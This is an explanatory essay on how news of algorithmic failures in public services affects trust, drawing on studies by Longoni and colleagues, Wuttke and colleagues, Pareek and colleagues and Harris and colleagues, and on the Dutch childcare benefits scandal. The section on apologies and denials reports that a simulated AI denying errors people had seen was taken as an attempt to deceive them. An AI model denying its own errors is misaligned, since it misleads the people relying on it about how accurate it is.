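In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied people who had only read about a failure. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants.

In one study, participants read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had worked out the new figure, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person employed by Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

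The gap was also about half a point in a nationally representative sample and among people with technical backgrounds who read about Michigan's false fraud findings. With a gap of this size, there is about a 60 per cent chance that a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would expect more errors than a randomly chosen reader of the other story.

Longoni and colleagues call the effect algorithmic transference. They explain it with research finding that people notice differences within their own group but see outsiders as alike. In one study, participants rated the similarity of algorithms to one another at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for officials. That difference statistically accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap in expected errors. People who did well on a 16-question test about AI generalised just as much as those who did badly.

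If people distrust the next algorithm because they think all algorithms are alike, telling them otherwise should reduce that distrust. The researchers told some participants that different states' algorithms came from different contractors and shared very few similarities. The average expectation of error from another algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. In another study, the researchers told participants that an algorithm would make a first calculation and a person would make the final decision. The average expectation of error was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm alone and 4.60 for a person alone.

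Three of the studies also asked whether people would apply for a service if they needed it. All answers are on a scale from 1 to 7, and higher reluctance scores mean people were less willing to apply.

| Service | Expected error: algorithm | Expected error: person | Reluctance: algorithm | Reluctance: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.77 | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Cash help for poor families | 5.24 | 4.24 | 3.97 | 2.93 |
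| Consumer protection | 5.32 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 3.56 |

The algorithm story made people more reluctant in all three studies, although the average answer for the two benefits was still on the willing side of the midpoint. Transference explains only part of this, since expected errors account for a quarter to a third of the gap in reluctance in the researchers' analysis. The rest must have another source, such as a dislike of being judged by software.

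The largest effect was on trust in an agency. After reading about a failure in one police department's efforts to prevent child abuse, participants rated their trust in a different department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person.

### What a made-up news story can't show

These studies compare a failed algorithm with a failed official, but none of those described in the article included people who had read about no failure. Some participants may have expected more errors from algorithms before they read anything. The best evidence against this objection comes from the study that stressed differences between algorithms, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite that message, but the message came close to telling participants what to think.

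Some of the stories about people were also hard to believe. One described a single poorly trained person miscalculating social security payments across the United Kingdom. Readers could reasonably conclude that an official in Arkansas would be nothing like that person.

It is also unclear how well these answers predict what people do. Most participants were paid about 35 cents to take a short survey in which they imagined needing a benefit. A parent who can't pay the rent may apply even if they don't trust the agency. But someone whose neighbour lost a home after a false accusation has a much stronger reason not to apply than someone who has read a paragraph about another state.

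Generalising from one government algorithm to another is sometimes reasonable. If Kentucky bought the same product as Arkansas, a failure in Arkansas would be excellent evidence about Kentucky's system. Longoni and colleagues think such similarity is unlikely, because agencies build their own algorithms or hire different contractors. An agency that wants people to judge its system separately should tell them who supplied it and how it performed in tests.

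### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, in cases going back to the mid-2000s. It demanded that they repay years of benefits, and many fell deep into debt. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

From 2013 the authority used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority's fraud teams also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to parents because they had used one of these agencies.

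The harshest part of the treatment came from a rule under which parents could lose the whole year's benefit if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. Suppose a family received €12,000 and could not account for €500 of its own contribution. A proportionate rule might have cost the family several hundred euros, but the authority could demand all €12,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

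Nobody can divide the blame exactly, but policy explains most of the severity, while the model helped decide who suffered. If the rule had been proportionate, many parents flagged by the same model would have faced an unfair check and a modest bill. Choosing whom to check at random under the existing rule would still have ruined families, though fewer of them because of their nationality. The false accusations also began years before the model was in use, so it can't have caused all of them.

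The scandal's effect on public trust is hard to separate from the effects of other events. The government fell during a pandemic lockdown, and any change in the polls that year could be due to the lockdown as much as the scandal. Rutte's party won the most seats in the election two months later. A fall in benefit claims would be ambiguous too, since parents' incomes and childcare needs also changed during the pandemic. A better test would compare claim rates between eligible parents who knew an accused family and similar parents who did not.

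The evidence that the scandal influenced officials is clearer. Amsterdam officials had it in mind when they set out to build Smart Check, the city's fairer welfare model. Generalising from the scandal was reasonable, because both systems selected benefit claims for investigation and could treat migrants unfairly.

### When people learn that their government uses AI

A government can lose trust by using AI even when nothing has gone wrong. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of government work on taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions people did the work, while others had AI doing it and listed the benefits. A third set listed both the benefits and a risk: that the government would become dependent on AI, that nobody could fully challenge the AI's decisions,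 or that its reasoning was opaque.

Hearing only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. But it also increased people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description included any of the three risks, trust fell below its level for human officials and people's sense of losing control rose to about 5.4. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

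People may like a faster service and still feel that they have less say, so a satisfaction survey taken soon after launch could miss the problem. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains encourage wider use, and this makes the risks more obvious.

The experiment did not include a human office with the same faults for comparison. People might object just as strongly to officials who give no reasons and hear no appeals. If so, the remedy would be to provide reasons and appeals, whether a person or an automated system makes the decision. The researchers also did not test whether describing a working appeal would restore trust. That would be a useful next experiment, because governments can offer a right to a review.

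### Apologies, denials and updates

Pareek and colleagues also tested ways to repair trust. Their simulated AI was right on 80 per cent of the first ten pictures, 20 per cent of the next ten and 80 per cent of the last ten. Before the last ten, each of five groups saw either an apology, a denial of blame, a promise to do better, a notice that the AI's model had been updated, or no message. Each group had 30 people for shapes and 30 for animals.

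After the run of errors, trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 out of 7 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Better accuracy alone restored only part of the lost trust. The update notice worked best, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did. Denying the errors worked worst. Participants had seen the mistakes themselves, and some thought the AI was trying to deceive them.

The apology came second, about 0.55 to 0.6 points ahead of denial. Pareek and colleagues call it effective but report no significant advantage over saying nothing. Some participants gave the AI another chance because it seemed to regret its errors, while others pointed out that software has no feelings. An apology from the organisation that chose the software would avoid this problem, but the experiment did not include one.

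The researchers suggest that the update notice worked partly because it implied an explanation for the errors, that a faulty model had caused them. But it also implied that somebody had fixed the fault. To learn which mattered, they would have to give one group only the explanation and another only the repair.

Participants had no losses to compensate, unlike people in real cases. The Dutch government offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, and Michigan also agreed to pay people it had wrongly accused. A payment can make good some of the loss, and it may be more convincing than an apology because it costs the organisation money. But it is weak evidence about how the next claim will be handled. A parent could accept the money, believe that the government was sorry, and still sensibly want to know whether the rule and the model had changed.

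### Admitting low confidence

A system might lose less trust if it flagged doubtful answers before people discovered the errors. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, asked 130 people to correct a program that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. In every set of 15 pictures, the program labelled five wrongly and marked those five with a yellow border to show low confidence. The five were cats and dogs for half the participants, and animals the program had never learned, such as squirrels, for the other half.

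| | Doubtful about unfamiliar animals | Doubtful about cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| How well people understood the program (out of 5) | 3.18 | 2.85 |
| Intention to rely on it (out of 7) | 3.60 | 3.51 |
| Errors corrected (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Time per correction | 9.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

People found it easier to understand doubt about a squirrel than doubt about a dog, but they were no more willing to rely on the program. They also worked faster and left more errors uncorrected, about 0.75 per set compared with 0.43. Harris and colleagues suggest that they may have become complacent. The evidence for the difference in understanding is fairly weak, because the result was only just significant and the researchers made six comparisons.

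Both groups saw warnings, so the experiment does not show whether reporting uncertainty is better than hiding it. Members of the same team tested this in unpublished work cited by Harris and colleagues. In that work, people performed better, decided faster and rated the program's performance more highly when it reported its confidence accurately than when it always reported high confidence.

The warnings in the experiment were also perfect, because every yellow border marked an error and every error had one. Even so, some participants checked every picture. A real detector raises many false alarms and misses some unfamiliar cases. If most warnings were false, people might stop reading them, and a missing warning could lead them to accept a confident error. An organisation should therefore say how often its warnings are right and what it will do for a person whose case triggers one.

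### Restoring trust and deserving it

In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the AI more after the update notice than they had at the start, although it was right 80 per cent of the time in both periods. The notice had produced trust that the AI's accuracy did not justify. The AI was simulated and no update had taken place, but its accuracy really had recovered from 20 per cent. The researchers did not test the more worrying case, in which the notice appears and the errors continue.

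Suppose a benefits chatbot is right half the time when people with unusual circumstances ask it questions. They can't tell which answers are right, and they accept half of them. Out of 100 answers, they accept 25 wrong ones. The agency then apologises and announces an update that doesn't make the chatbot any more accurate for these people. If they now accept 80 per cent of its answers, they accept 40 wrong ones out of 100, even though a trust survey would show an improvement.

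The remedies in Longoni and colleagues' studies carry the same risk. Participants became more confident when they read that a person would make the final decision, but they saw only a description of that person. Michigan's investigators did not prevent thousands of wrong fraud findings, so an agency could truthfully advertise human oversight and still make many mistakes.

An organisation that wants to deserve trust should repair the system and test it again on the people it failed before announcing the change. A first repair can fail, as when Waymo's first software update for closed freeway lanes did not keep its cars out of them. The announcement should give the error rate for the affected group before and after the repair, since the average over all users could improve while that group's results stay the same. It should also name the cases that still fail, so that people in those cases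 know to use another route.

The organisation can then check whether its message helped people judge the system or merely reassured them. It would show a mix of right and wrong answers, including some about unfamiliar cases, to users who had seen the message and users who had not. The message helped if it made people accept more of the right answers but no more of the wrong ones. If it made them accept more of both, the organisation should rewrite it.
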